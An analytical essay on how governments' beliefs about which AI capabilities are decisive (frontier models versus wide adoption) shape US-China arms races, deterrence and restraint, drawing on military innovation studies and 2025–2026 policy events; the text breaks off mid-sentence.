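# How National Beliefs About Decisive AI Capabilities Affect Arms Races, Deterrence and Restraint

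## What it means for a state to have a theory of decisive AI

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, but they disagree about which part of it matters. Some officials expect the most advanced models to determine which state prevails. Others think the advantage will go to the state that uses ordinary AI in the most factories and offices, and some military planners care mainly about a few uses in war. These beliefs shape what a state builds, what it fears in a rival and what it would agree to give up.

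Officials can interpret the same AI technology very differently. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Washington treated DeepSeek's rise as part of a contest for dominance, while Chinese city and provincial officials treated its models as tools. President Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win", as Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 local governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. Guiyang used it for a municipal hotline and an emergency dispatch system, and Beijing's city government offered businesses an "AI civil servant" to help with registration forms.

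The comparison is not quite fair, because a foreign success worries any government more than a domestic one does, and China's central government had not said whether it would adopt DeepSeek. Still, the two reactions differed in whether they focused on who is ahead or on what the technology is good for.

A national theory is a government's working belief about which AI capabilities will determine wealth, military power and influence. Few governments write this belief down in full, and officials can act on it for years without debating it thoroughly. A strategic bet is the money, people and policy that a state commits based on its national theory. Outsiders can see much of the bet in budgets, export rules and construction sites, but they have to infer the theory behind it.

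Speeches are weak evidence of what a state believes about decisive AI. In his address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), President Xi Jinping grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and wanted "all sectors and businesses" to benefit. This fits the belief that AI's benefits will come from wide use. But he was addressing foreign guests, and he also promised developing countries 5,000 training places. He might well have said the same things whatever Chinese planners privately thought about the most advanced models.

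### What a state can bet on

The frontier bet is that the most capable models, and whoever has them first, will decide the contest. It usually comes with a view of where the technology is heading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them in nearly all of it. Writers do not keep the two terms separate. Michael Horowitz's 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* places a single "super-intelligent" general AI at the far end of its scale. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an overview for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), defines superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in all fields. So an official who talks about AGI may mean either. A machine that could do a good engineer's job would change an economy,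 but it might not overturn the balance of power.

A feedback loop could make first place very valuable. Segal argues that if advanced models can speed up AI research itself, the gap between leaders and followers could widen until the followers never catch up. A lead of a few months, which would stay that short without some such mechanism, would then grow into a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on rivals.

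US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks about AI in April 2026 fit together only if someone can turn a short lead into a lasting one. He described Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, as a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China. He also put the American lead at three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* quotes him as saying that if the United States does not win in AI, "then it's game over".

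A state that makes the adoption bet believes that the widest and best use of good-enough AI across the economy and armed forces will decide the contest. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes many sectors and brings its benefits through slow, wide adoption. Paul Scharre's 2021 article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the historical case. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew only 7 percent in Russia. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre suspects that AI's larger long-run advantages will likewise come from outside the military.

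Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raises an objection to the adoption bet in *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He points out that a country can waste time building "scaffolding", the extra software that makes a model useful in a particular workplace, only to find that the next generation of models works without it. If that happened often enough, a late adopter with better models could overtake an early one.

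A state can also bet on particular military uses of AI without holding any view about AGI. Horowitz describes three such uses: directing machines such as drone swarms, interpreting information (the US military's Project Maven, for instance, set out to automate the analysis of drone video), and command and control, where systems make forecasts that guide or trigger action. Such a bet needs a theory of victory, an account of how the new capability would win a war or a contest. An explanation of how drone swarms would stop an invasion fleet might qualify, but the claim that a state's drones will be smarter does not.

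It also needs a military innovation, a major change in how armed forces fight that combines technology, doctrine and organisation. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but at first wanted its aircraft as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies instead used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

These bets rest largely on different assumptions about how quickly rivals can copy AI capabilities. Horowitz reasons that if commercial research drives military AI, the capabilities will spread fast and being first will be worth little. If the uses that matter come out of defence laboratories, or if the cost of computing shuts out all but the richest, the early leaders will keep their edge. He left the question open in 2018, and it remains open. Governments also mix their bets. Ball describes the American strategy as a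 wager on computing power and advanced models, but he also calls adoption a core theme of the Action Plan he worked on. A government's theory is clearest from what it chooses to protect when it cannot pay for everything.

### Why AI divides opinion more than a missile does

Rival militaries know what missiles are for, even if they disagree about how many to buy, but they have less basis for agreeing on what AI is for. Horowitz and Scharre both compare AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and Horowitz notes that tagging holiday photographs and sorting drone footage involve much the same image-recognition task. More recently, Anthropic said that some of its Mythos model's cyber capabilities came from general improvements rather than deliberate training, as ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports. An intelligence service that watched only weapons programmes would have missed them.

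No one knows what form the technology will take. Horowitz confined his analysis to narrow systems, built for one task such as playing Go, because he expected these to matter most to armed forces over the following two decades. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers thought a machine would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. Eight years later, governments are quarrelling over general models. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies expect scaling laws to hold, meaning that models will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add data, computing power and size. If they do, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, though other researchers doubt this.

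Ball compares the two countries to ships sailing for a destination neither can see, an image he prefers to a race with a finish line. A government therefore has to commit its money before there is enough evidence to know which theory is right. The early evidence is also easy to read as support for either theory. Believers in the frontier feel vindicated when a new model astonishes people, and believers in adoption feel vindicated when a competitor matches it some months later.

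A state can end up making a bet on AI that its leaders did not fully choose, because private companies build much of the technology. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington invested in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. He adds that the leading companies understand the technology better than their regulators do. Governments therefore learn what AI can do partly from the people selling it, who have an obvious interest in the frontier bet being correct. Ball goes further, arguing that the American bet on computing power is less the government's strategy than that of the AI companies and the big cloud providers.

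### From belief to restraint

Such beliefs affect other states in steps. A government that believes some AI capability will be decisive spends accordingly. A rival sees part of that spending and interprets it using its own theory. If the rival is alarmed, it responds, and its response changes what the first government believes and fears. By the time anyone proposes limits, both sides enter negotiations with the conclusions they have already drawn about each other.

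States cannot easily see what AI systems their rivals have. Scharre notes that AI systems are harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever runs in it. Interpreting the evidence is harder still because of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks about a technology as one does oneself. Officials who hold the frontier bet may see a dash to superintelligence in a new data centre that a rival means to use for hospital software, while those who hold the adoption bet may dismiss a rival's sincere talk of superintelligence as salesmanship.

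Alarm is the point at which leaders treat a rival's AI as an urgent threat and change policy because of it. It can arise even when nobody intends harm, through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Scharre takes this idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and adds Charles Glaser's refinement that making a rival less secure may usefully deter it from aggression, but does damage when the rival reacts and both end up worse off. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas spurred Germany's interest in chemical weapons, and the result was more suffering on both sides and no significant advantage for either.

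Mythos set off something similar on a smaller scale, although a company took the first step. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a limited version to selected firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive work. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC, translated by ChinaTalk, saw the arrangement as a danger to China. Chinese banks and hospitals run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws, and Chinese security firms would have to find and patch those flaws on their own.

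*China champions open AI to the world*, in The Next Web, cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources as saying that by August Chinese officials feared someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. They were drafting possible sanctions on American AI firms in case Washington moved first. This falls just short of alarm as defined above, because no policy had yet changed. It also doesn't prove that Beijing had accepted the frontier bet, since a government can fear one weapon and still doubt that the best model will decide everything.

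A state that does take alarm can build faster, restrict what the rival may buy, or try deterrence. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by convincing it that acting would not be worthwhile. Deterrence by denial convinces the rival that the attempt would fail, for instance because defenders have already patched the software it would attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the rival afterwards, for instance through sanctions or retaliation. Either way, the result depends on how much the rival values what it hopes to gain. Leaders who believe that second place in AI means permanent subjection will put up with a great deal of punishment to avoid it.

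Those same leaders may consider a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The adoption bet gives much less reason for one, since thousands of ordinary firms using AI offer no single target and no last moment at which to strike. Rivals could also practice mutual restraint, which is any arrangement, formal or tacit, that limits what they build or use. How much a state thinks it would give up under such an arrangement also depends on its theory. A government that never expected much from the most advanced models, for example, would see little loss in a ban on them.

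### Whose belief it is, and whether it is one

Leaders, armed forces, firms and scientists in one country may hold different theories of decisive AI, which shorthand such as "Washington believes" or "Beijing fears" obscures. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, barring foreigners from using them, when the company was already on a Pentagon blacklist. As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it, one part of the government deemed Anthropic too dangerous for its own use and another too dangerous for foreign use. The blacklisting may not reflect a theory of AI, since Segal describes it as an apparent attempt to punish the company after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

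According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commerce Department ended its directive on 30 June, so a foreign analyst who had inferred the American theory from that order would have had to start again within three weeks. Officials also disagreed about how urgent the matter was. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported a turf clash in which Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly on Mythos.

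Views within China are no more uniform. Brookings finds that Chinese AI companies talk about AGI less than American ones do, but names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as an exception. City governments, meanwhile, were using DeepSeek's product to fill in forms. This gap between firm and state also matters when one side accuses the other. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that in July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Researchers responded that evidence was lacking, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Even if proven, the allegation would show what one company did to keep up, but would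 be little evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks will decide the contest.

A state's AI strategy can reflect constraint as well as belief. Segal puts the US share of the world's AI chip cluster performance at about 75 percent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 percent. A government in China's position has good reason to favour small, cheap models whatever it thinks about superintelligence. A separate CFR article says China is pursuing its different strategy "by choice or by necessity", and Brookings likewise points to both industry constraints and government policy. A JPMorganChase report argues more confidently that the two countries differ in their theories of how to win, not just in how they allocate resources. That may be right, but the allocations cannot establish it. Ball observes that each country has settled on the strategy that suits its strengths, which are software and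 finance for the United States and mass manufacturing for China, and we would expect that pattern whether the strategies came from conviction or necessity.

Scarcity can also hold back adoption, because serving a model to millions of people takes chips too. Thome found that shortages of computing infrastructure and energy were limiting the use of AI in Chinese local government.

If a government that had stayed out of the frontier race got more chips, its response would show whether belief or constraint had kept it out. It would join the race if it had only lacked chips, but use the new ones in its factories if it doubted the frontier's value. Over time, a constraint can also shape belief. The CFR article calls "self-serving" the growing argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models are not the most strategic path. People do persuade themselves that the option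 open to them is the right one, and Americans have their own reasons to find the frontier bet persuasive, since they have most of the chips and the companies that sell the leading models.

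## How governments and armed forces come to believe in a new technology

Scarcity can push a government towards one theory of AI or another, but armed forces have also disagreed about technologies available to all of them. Since the 1980s, a small academic field called military innovation studies has tried to explain why. Its scholars mostly study why armies change how they fight, rather than what governments believe. But an army that reorganises around a technology has usually formed a view of what the technology is for, so their findings are a reasonable place to start.

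Adam Grissom's 2006 survey of research on military innovation identified four schools of thought, which trace change to relations between civilians and soldiers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture (Griffin 2017, *Military Innovation Studies*). Grissom argued that all four focused mainly on decisions by ministers and generals and neglected changes that began among troops in the field.

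### Ministers, generals and front-line troops

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars to test two theories. Organisation theory predicts that military bureaucracies will protect their routines, while balance-of-power theory predicts that states will adapt as rivals grow more dangerous. Balance-of-power theory explained the cases better. In Posen's account, change starts when a foreign threat alarms civilian leaders. They intervene because officers seldom overhaul their own service, and they find allies among "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who will work with outsiders.

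Britain's air defences are the best-known case. Many British airmen thought that bombers would decide any war. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* quotes one aviator who said this belief had "religious force, with Bomber Command as the priesthood". Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, nevertheless put fighters first, and in 1938 the government cut bomber production to build more fighters. Fighter Command, with the help of radar, won the Battle of Britain two years later.

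Historians dispute how much of this change civilians brought about. *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, an article in the Royal Air Force's own journal, challenges the view that the service neglected its fighters before the war. If officers had been working on air defence all along, ministers sped up the change but did not start it. Posen's model also doesn't explain which technology leaders will trust, though a threat may convince them that they must act. France faced the same German threat as Britain but adopted the defensive doctrine associated with the Maginot Line.

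Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that military officers lead innovation. Senior commanders work out a new theory of victory and, as Small Wars Journal (2025) summarises the argument, open paths to promotion for younger officers who share it. The promotions matter because officers who specialise in an unproven weapon risk their careers. If the service never gives them command, they retire and the service loses the idea. Griffin adds that Rosen saw this as a struggle between branches of one service, with the new theory emerging when its supporters win. A review on Rosen's publisher's page notes that he found innovation easier in peacetime than in war, and that it owed little to civilian leaders or to better intelligence about likely enemies, which is hard to reconcile with Posen's account.

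Ukraine's experience seems to weaken Rosen's view of wartime innovation, as the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko argues in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial drones to make up for their smaller numbers. Front-line soldiers and volunteers tested tactics, and the ones that worked spread. By 2024–2025, Ukrainian forces were using thousands of unmanned systems a day. In February 2024 the government created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch. Ukraine made this change in about two years, whereas Rosen's model would predict decades.

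Zhuiko concludes that Rosen had described how fast industrial-age armies could change. He may be right, but one country fighting for its survival is limited evidence. The new branch also gives drone specialists a service of their own in which to win promotion, which Rosen thought essential.

Armies don't always learn from their units' successes in the field. German crews in the Spanish Civil War turned the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun on tanks, but the German army's 1937 review dismissed its use as an anti-tank weapon. Griffin cites similar doubts about the British army in Afghanistan, where Sergio Catignani found that good improvisation at lower levels can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn.

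Rivalry between services can also shape what an army believes about a new technology. In Andrew Bacevich's account, US Army generals redesigned their divisions for a nuclear battlefield between the Korean and Vietnam wars, partly to compete with the air force for money. Officers can sincerely believe in a technology even if that belief began in a budget fight.

### A Soviet theory of American weapons

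*The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) examines a difference between countries that none of these models explains well. From the 1970s, the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel all faced the same new technologies: precision-guided weapons, better sensors, and computers that could link the two. They developed a theory of these technologies at different times and by different routes. Adamsky attributes this to strategic culture, meaning the habits of thought that a country's defence establishment brings to war.

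His chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* begins with a problem that Soviet planners faced in Europe. Their forces had to spread out to survive a nuclear strike but mass to break through NATO's lines. They decided to attack in echelons, or waves, which would wait well to the rear and move up only when the offensive began. By the mid-1970s NATO had realised that its defences could not hold against such an attack. The Americans turned to the new weapons to hit the later waves before they arrived, and in 1982 the US Army published a doctrine for doing so, AirLand Battle.

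Soviet officers had started theorising well before then. They had already identified two revolutions in twentieth-century warfare, one caused by tanks and aircraft and the other by nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s they announced a third, the military-technical revolution. Soviet forecasters were already asking how science would change war before a debate about how to counter Western doctrine fed into their work, so the theory was not simply a reaction to NATO. Adamsky thinks it needed both the forecasting and the debate.

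Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977, championed a theory of warfare centred on the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network in which automated command would link sensors on the ground, in the air and in space to long-range precision weapons. An army could then find a target and destroy it before it moved. In 1984 Ogarkov said that such technology could raise the destructive potential of conventional weapons at least tenfold, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a report by the Washington defence think tank CSBA.

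The theory implied that if conventional weapons could do much of what tactical nuclear weapons could, a major war in Europe might stay conventional throughout. Defenders would also gain, because they could strike an attacker on the march and choose when the fighting began. In 1983 the General Staff drew up its first vision of an entirely conventional war in Europe. The officers took their concept of operations from the Soviet theory of "deep operations" of the 1930s and applied the new technology to it.

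Ogarkov did much of what Rosen's model requires. He had a theory of victory, officers known for their writing on future war took key posts after his promotion, and from 1980 he tested the ideas in large exercises. But the Soviet Union never fully put them into practice. Ogarkov fell out with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over Afghanistan and procurement, and lost his post in September 1984. Around the same time, he wrote that there were not yet enough of the new weapons. The Soviet economy never produced enough of them, and the leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms began in 1985, would not fund them.

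The Americans did have the weapons. In 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said they had the potential for "revolutionizing warfare". That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined its work on them in a project called Assault Breaker. But in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky argues that most of the defence establishment saw the weapons as a way to make existing forces more effective. For about a decade it drew few conclusions about how those forces should be organised or what wars would be like.

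The Americans knew about the Soviet theory. The CIA translated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974 and had articles from the General Staff's classified journal. Its analysts described the reconnaissance-strike idea accurately, but US intelligence still predicted only "evolutionary improvements in individual systems". Senior Pentagon officials concluded that if reconnaissance-strike weapons worried Moscow, the United States should buy more of them.

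Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalls reaching the same conclusion in his foreword to Andrew Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002). He asked Krepinevich only in late 1990 or early 1991 to assess whether the Soviet officers had been right about the future of war. The panels that worked on the question agreed "that the Russian theorists were right".

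American specialists treated the reconnaissance-strike complex as an entirely Soviet invention, while a Soviet military dictionary listed it as a foreign term. The Soviets considered it foreign because their officers had studied American weapons tests and inferred a more ambitious plan than the Americans had.

The historian Azar Gat objects that the Americans were not really behind, because they and their NATO allies were devising doctrines for the new weapons while the Soviets were theorising. Adamsky finds this chronology persuasive, but replies that the Western doctrines dealt with a narrower problem, how to stop the second wave, and did not change the general understanding of war. His reply seems fair, but it means the length of the American delay depends on how ambitious a theory must be to count.

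Israel used such weapons in battle before it had a theory of them. In the summer of 1982 Syria moved surface-to-air missiles into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs*, another of Adamsky's chapters, recounts how the Israeli air force destroyed 19 missile batteries in the first two hours. In the next few hours it shot down more than 20 Syrian aircraft without losing any of its own. Drones watched the area continuously, and commanders passed targets to the aircraft and missiles in real time, as Ogarkov's officers had been describing.

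Israeli commanders took the battle as proof of their talent for combining good technology with improvisation, and did not change their doctrine. Reformers wanted a defensive strategy based on precision fire, while traditionalists wanted tanks to carry the war into enemy territory. Yitzhak Rabin, the defence minister, bought the new weapons and added them to the existing force. The army began to develop a theory only in the 1990s, after the American campaign against Iraq in 1991 impressed many Israeli experts. The retired generals and academics who led the work borrowed much of their vocabulary from Soviet writers.

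A state can therefore buy a technology without having a theory of it, or develop an elaborate theory and never field the weapons, so either one is weak evidence of the other. A large order of AI chips may reflect little more than a wish not to fall behind, which is how Adamsky describes much American weapons buying in the 1970s.

The cultural explanation is the least secure part of his account. He attributes the American sequence to a habit of seeking technical answers to military problems, and the Soviet one to a tradition in which theory came before equipment. Robert Farley, in *Sunday Book Review* (2010), doubted that the framework could predict such outcomes and not only explain them afterwards. The explanation also does not easily account for Marshall's office, whose members shared the national culture of the rest of the Pentagon.

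Having a theory first does not make it correct, either. Soviet officers were planning for a huge conventional war while their army fought guerrillas in Afghanistan, where the new ideas made little difference. In a review that Adamsky's publisher quotes, H. R. McMaster wrote that later conflicts had "exposed fundamental flaws" in what became the orthodox view of this revolution.

### Money, habits and engineers

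In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz asks who can copy a military innovation once it exists. In his theory of adoption capacity, this depends on the innovation's financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is how much the innovation costs, which depends partly on whether the technology also has commercial uses. Organisational capital is a force's ability to absorb disruptive change, which is low when the force defines its main task narrowly, rarely experiments and has long-established elites to protect. The first nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required relatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, and few navies have mastered them.

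Success can make it harder for an armed force to change. The Royal Navy's mastery of battleships helps to explain why it misjudged the aircraft carrier. Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States could make the same mistake with AI, because it is hard to argue for change in a force that thinks it is already ahead. Cheap swarms of drones, for example, might make large ships and aircraft look like a waste of money, and would threaten the standing of the people who command them. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is better at explaining which states can adopt an innovation than which will want to. It does not explain why a rich state with a flexible army might see no use for a technology.

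In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that states rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than their rivals do, and that this depends more on a wide supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. He disputes the common view that states rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while their lead lasts.

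One of Ding's cases is the American rise between 1870 and 1914. Germany arguably led the new science-based industries, and its firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes just before the First World War. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. Historians estimate that by the end of the period, American factory workers each produced about twice as much as British ones and clearly more than German ones. This fits Ding's argument, but the United States also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and high wages that made machines worth buying, so this case alone can't show how much the engineers contributed.

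Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their case. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects armed forces broadly and late, often indirectly through gains elsewhere in the economy. They also argue that it favours states with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Electricity gave armed forces the telegraph, the searchlight and the radio, and powered the factories that supplied them. The radar that helped Fighter Command in 1940 came into use more than fifty years after the first public power stations opened. An observer in the 1880s who tried to predict which electric weapon would decide the next war would have missed these broader and later effects.

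AI may spread faster than this timetable suggests, because AI that automates research could improve itself and help its users adopt it, which electricity could not do. This challenges a central part of Ding's argument, because if a shortage of skilled engineers slows adoption, AI that does engineering work would ease that shortage.

Defenders of the slow pattern reply that after the research is done, someone still has to buy the equipment, train people to use it, and decide who may act on its advice. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that plans to deter a rival from developing superintelligence assume that effective military use will follow from development. The Cold War cases give reason to doubt that assumption, since Soviet officers could not get the systems their theory called for built, and Israeli officers took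 a decade to rethink their doctrine after a major success.

The reply is more convincing for tank divisions than for software that attacks other software. A tank division will take years to change however fast the research goes, but the software needs no new factories, and operators could use it soon after it works. Ukraine's drone forces also suggest that a country under attack can shorten the delay a great deal.

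### What the explanations predict about AI bets

Each of these explanations has implications for whether a government will back frontier models or wide adoption, though none was designed to predict that choice.

| Explanation | What it predicts about an AI bet | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Posen: foreign threat and civilian intervention | Leaders change the bet after a rival frightens them, and impose it on reluctant officers | A frightened government leaves the choice to its armed forces, and they change course unprompted |
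| Rosen: theory of victory and promotion | A military bet lasts where senior officers can explain how AI would win and promote its specialists | AI transforms a force that keeps sidelining its AI specialists |
| Horowitz: adoption capacity | States prefer bets they can afford and that leave their senior officers' status alone | A poor, rigid force takes up expensive and disruptive uses first |
| Adamsky: strategic culture | States with similar models form different theories, in line with older habits | States with different traditions settle on the same theory once they have the same tools |
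| Ding: spread of general-purpose technologies | The adoption bet pays best for states with many capable engineers, whatever their leaders believe | A state with the best models but few skilled users pulls ahead and stays there |

Unlike the other predictions, Ding's is mainly about which strategy will succeed, rather than which one a government will choose. Leaders could easily choose badly by his standard, because record-breaking models get far more news coverage than the slow retraining of engineers.

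The predictions also overlap. If a country with few advanced chips adopts cheap models and trains its officers to value them, adoption capacity and strategic culture could each explain why. Rosen's explanation is the narrowest here. It can help predict whether an air force will take drone swarms seriously, but a country betting on frontier models needs money and power stations that generals don't control, so the civilians in Posen's account matter more.

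### When companies lead

Posen and Rosen both assume that the state leads innovation, and disagree mainly about whether ministers or officers start it. That assumption fits AI much less well than it fit the precision weapons of the 1970s, which the Pentagon planned and paid for. Lonergan points out that AI innovation comes largely from private companies, whose interests may differ from their government's.

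Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, describe a trade-off for states that depend on companies' expertise. Companies work faster when left alone, but they may neglect what the state needs or let the technology reach a rival. If the state supervises them closely, it loses some of their expertise. Rapid technological change favours light rules, and strong rivalry with another power favours control. When a state badly needs both expertise and control, Johansen and Kruck expect strict regulation backed by sanctions.

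Johansen and Kruck don't expect any arrangement to last, because each one leaves the government dissatisfied. They say the United States has moved through four approaches to military AI in recent decades, in turn: building capacity jointly with companies, light regulation, trying to build capacity inside the government, and hard regulation. The Commerce Department's short-lived export controls on Anthropic's models look like a faster shift of the same kind, though a single order is weak evidence. Johansen and Kruck expect the trade-off in advanced democratic military powers, so their theory may not apply to China.

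The older explanations still apply to part of the process. Companies build the models, but senior officers decide whether to reorganise a force around them, and the services decide whom to promote. Governments have less control, however, over which capabilities appear and when. A defence ministry that funds a weapon for ten years has that long to think about how to use it, whereas a company can release a model that changes what is possible before anyone in the ministry has considered it.

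When AI companies argue to governments for the frontier bet, they usually explain how they will reach a powerful model and say much less about how an army would win with it. Their argument is therefore seldom a theory of victory in Rosen's sense. An official can accept it and commit billions because of it, even though the question of how an army would win with the model remains open.

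## The American bet on frontier models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made one of the few detailed attempts to explain how a powerful model would win a war. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War as its example. An American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign, with 292 coalition deaths compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country that reached superintelligence one to three years before its rivals might then outclass them as badly as the coalition outclassed Iraq.

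He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the losing side. Better sensors could find submarines that are now too quiet to track, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's missiles before launch. This comes close to a theory of victory, though he gives only a sentence or so to what might slow it down.

### Why a lead of months might matter

Supporters of the frontier bet argue that a lead of even a few months matters a great deal because of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If automated research ran ten times as fast as research does now, a rival three months behind would lack two and a half years of progress at today's pace. But the rival would go through the same acceleration three months later, so the lead would be decisive only if the leader used it quickly or found a way to widen it.

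Aschenbrenner thinks the leader might use its advantage quickly. The first superintelligent systems might be good enough at hacking to shut down a rival's armed forces before the rival had anything comparable. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, relies more on the lead growing. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which let it do more with the chips it has. As models take over more of the research, this cycle speeds up. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they act soon.

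Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, doubts that anyone could use a short lead. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that unless Washington were willing to launch an untested system in an all-out first strike, its advantage could disappear within weeks or months. Even a successful attack would bring devastating retaliation. He also points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, which supports his view that a country can have a lead without being able to exploit it.

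A lead could also allow more caution. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, whereas a country two months ahead would have no margin. People who fear advanced AI therefore have their own reason to want the United States to be ahead.

Supporters of the frontier bet now say the acceleration has started. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In May, Anthropic had already said that developers were increasingly using AI to help train new models. It expected transformative AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. Both statements come from one company, and neither is a measurement of AI progress.

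Faster progress also may not lengthen the American lead. If Chinese companies speed up by the same amount, the Americans will stay the same number of months ahead, and the case for the frontier bet will again depend on what they can do in those months.

### How the theory reached government

American officials worried about Chinese AI before they worried much about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the concern to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared enough. The commission wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

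What happened next fits Rosen's theory that a new idea takes hold when its supporters win promotion, although these supporters were civilians. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before working at the commission. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, he was one of several people behind the export controls whose careers overlapped at the Washington think tank CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology) and the White House science office. Two others in that group, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

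In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and senior officials then grew more concerned about AGI. Many in Washington came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. This timing suggests that fear of AGI did more to extend the controls than to start them, though it may have influenced some of the people who designed them.

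In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited access to American AI technology around the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, cite reports that the administration adopted both this rule and the chip controls partly because it wanted an AGI lead over China.

### What the Trump administration means by winning

Trump's officials still described AI as a race but disagreed about what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that America would win if the world ran on "the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. This resembles the adoption bet, but Sacks was talking about foreigners buying American products, and a country could sell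 AI abroad successfully while its own hospitals and factories used it poorly.

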